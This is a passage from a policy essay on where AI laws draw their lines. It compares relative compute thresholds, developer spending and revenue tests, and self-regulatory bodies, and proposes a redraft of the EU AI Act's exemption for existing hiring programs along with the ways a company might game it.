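However, the relative threshold has a serious weakness when the concern is dangerous abilities. If the largest model used 5 × 10^26 operations, the line is at 5 × 10^25 and a model with 10^26 is covered. Once a competitor trains a model with 3 × 10^27, the line rises to 3 × 10^26 and the model with 10^26 becomes exempt, although its abilities have not changed. Lawmakers could keep a model covered once it has crossed the line, but a new model with the same abilities would still be exempt.

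Developers in the middle of a long training run also can't know where the threshold will be when they finish. The forecast describes a rule that would fix the threshold for three months at a time, which helps only with short runs. The regulator must also know the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret. A relative threshold is therefore better for choosing which models to inspect first than for deciding which ones to exempt from a rule about weapons or hacking.

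### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most disputes about models by regulating the companies that build them. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the number only as an illustration.

Under this approach, a covered developer might have to report regularly on dangerous abilities in every model it trains, stores or deploys. It would gain nothing by calling a new model an update of an old one, because the duty would apply to both. Such a law could also cover risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as theft of research secrets, sabotage by employees, or hundreds of small models working together.

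The most obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to split the company. A developer that spends $1.8 billion could create two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators are already familiar with this tactic. Banking law, for example, counts companies under common control together, and labour law can treat closely integrated firms as one employer. A sudden split would also be easy to notice because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A looser partnership, in which independent companies each pay for part of the training, would be harder to classify.

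Ball and Ramakrishnan take a second objection more seriously. If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a law that covers only the developers that spend the most will miss many of those models. They argue that the largest developers will still pose distinctive risks, but admit that they have no very good answer for the other developers. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in comments on a California policy report that compute thresholds combined with other measures are currently preferable to developer-level thresholds.

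The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz favours a test based on revenue. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, it argues that training costs are hard to calculate when several companies train a model in stages. The difficulty is real, but the firm invests in start-ups that a revenue test would exempt, and revenue is an even weaker indicator than spending of what a company is building.

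Another proposal is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules bind its members by law. In the version Lawfare describes, all frontier developers would have to follow the organisation's rules and could appeal to a federal supervisor and then to the courts. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organisation or that the organisation would stifle companies. The proposal would still need a definition of a frontier developer.

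None of these proposals would help the applicants whom Early's program rejects. Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly exclude systems that perform only one task, and most companies that sell hiring software spend far less than $1 billion.

### A redraft of the exemption for hiring programs

Article 111 could treat existing hiring programs as follows:

1. A provider may register a program by 2 December 2027 if at least five employers outside its corporate group already use it.
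2. The provider must deposit a working copy, list the program's uses and let the authority test it on a confidential set of applications.
3. A registered program needs no redesign or conformity assessment until 2 August 2030. From December 2027, however, its provider must monitor it and report serious errors, and employers must assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants about it.
4. The exemption ends early if the program gains a new use. It also ends if all changes since registration, taken together, reduce accuracy or widen the gap in selection rates between any two groups by more than 2 percentage points.
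5. The authority may ignore a sale, a company split or a new product name whose main purpose is to obtain or extend an exemption.

The third rule follows Shavell's distinction between durable precautions and continuing ones. Under the fourth, a correction that narrows one gap without widening another doesn't end the exemption, so Early can correct its treatment of parental leave. It can also switch to a newer language model if its results don't get worse. This is generous, but it lasts only until 2030.

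Early could try to evade the redraft in several ways:

Early could rush its launch by giving five employers a steep discount in November 2027. This would work unless the authority proved that the sales were a sham. But Early would gain only 32 months of relief, and only from some of the duties.

Early could change its program in small steps and stay within the 2-point limit. If each monthly retraining widens the gap between older and younger applicants by 0.3 points, the gap exceeds the limit after the seventh. Early could stop after the sixth and keep the extra 1.8 points of bias until 2030. It could also try to make the program perform well only on the authority's test, so officials would have to keep replacing the test applications.

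**Moving the change elsewhere.** Early could leave the registered program alone and sell a separate add-on that adjusts its scores. The add-on would be a new hiring system, so it would have to comply. But if employers made the adjustments themselves in a spreadsheet, the authority would probably never find out. To catch this, it would have to test the shortlists employers actually use, which is far more expensive than testing one program.

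**Denying the purpose.** Early could sell its program as a tool for sorting documents without mentioning hiring. The redraft would not prevent this, because the program would not be high-risk. An employer that turned the tool into a hiring system would take on the provider's duties, but might not know it. Early couldn't declare its ranking too minor to matter, because the Act always treats a system in a listed field as high-risk if it profiles people.

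A company in a country without a working market surveillance authority may ignore the rule because it reasonably doubts that anyone will ask for its deposited copy. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU countries had told the Commission the contact point for their authorities.

Early could also lobby for a later end date, and no drafting can prevent that. But a register would at least show legislators how many programs were still exempt and how they had performed.

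### What tighter lines cost

The redraft is much longer than the sentence it would replace, and every addition gives lawyers something to dispute. Bullock and colleagues explain that when a law's scope is uncertain, cautious companies do more than it requires and others break it by accident. The public also pays for the extra enforcement and litigation. A broad power to designate models or punish avoidance increases this uncertainty. The advocacy group ARI alleges in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, companies can neither game the criteria nor prepare to meet them.

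Money spent on policing a line also can't be spent on other safety work. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators would audit training records in detail to catch developers just below a compute threshold, without making anyone safer. Regulation of hiring programs could have the same problem. If registration and testing cost €20,000 per program, 2,000 programs would cost €40 million before anyone corrected any bias. For a program that five small shops use, €20,000 might be more than the exemption is worth.

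Political opposition may be the largest drawback of rules that are harder to game. An early version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others expected to perform as well as such a model did in 2024, including efficient and distilled models. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a cost floor of $100 million, which narrowed the bill's scope. The governor vetoed it anyway, and SB 53 kept the simple compute threshold. The EU's 2026 amendments also moved toward simplicity by shortening the registration form for systems in listed fields whose providers claim the systems are not high-risk.

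Some of these repairs are harder to put in place than others. An end date is easy to understand and makes the law more certain. A register costs more but gives honest companies proof of their exemption. Anti-avoidance clauses and discretionary powers create the most uncertainty, and they need capable officials, whom many EU countries don't yet have. A legislature with limited support should therefore insist on the end date first, even if it has to give up the rest.
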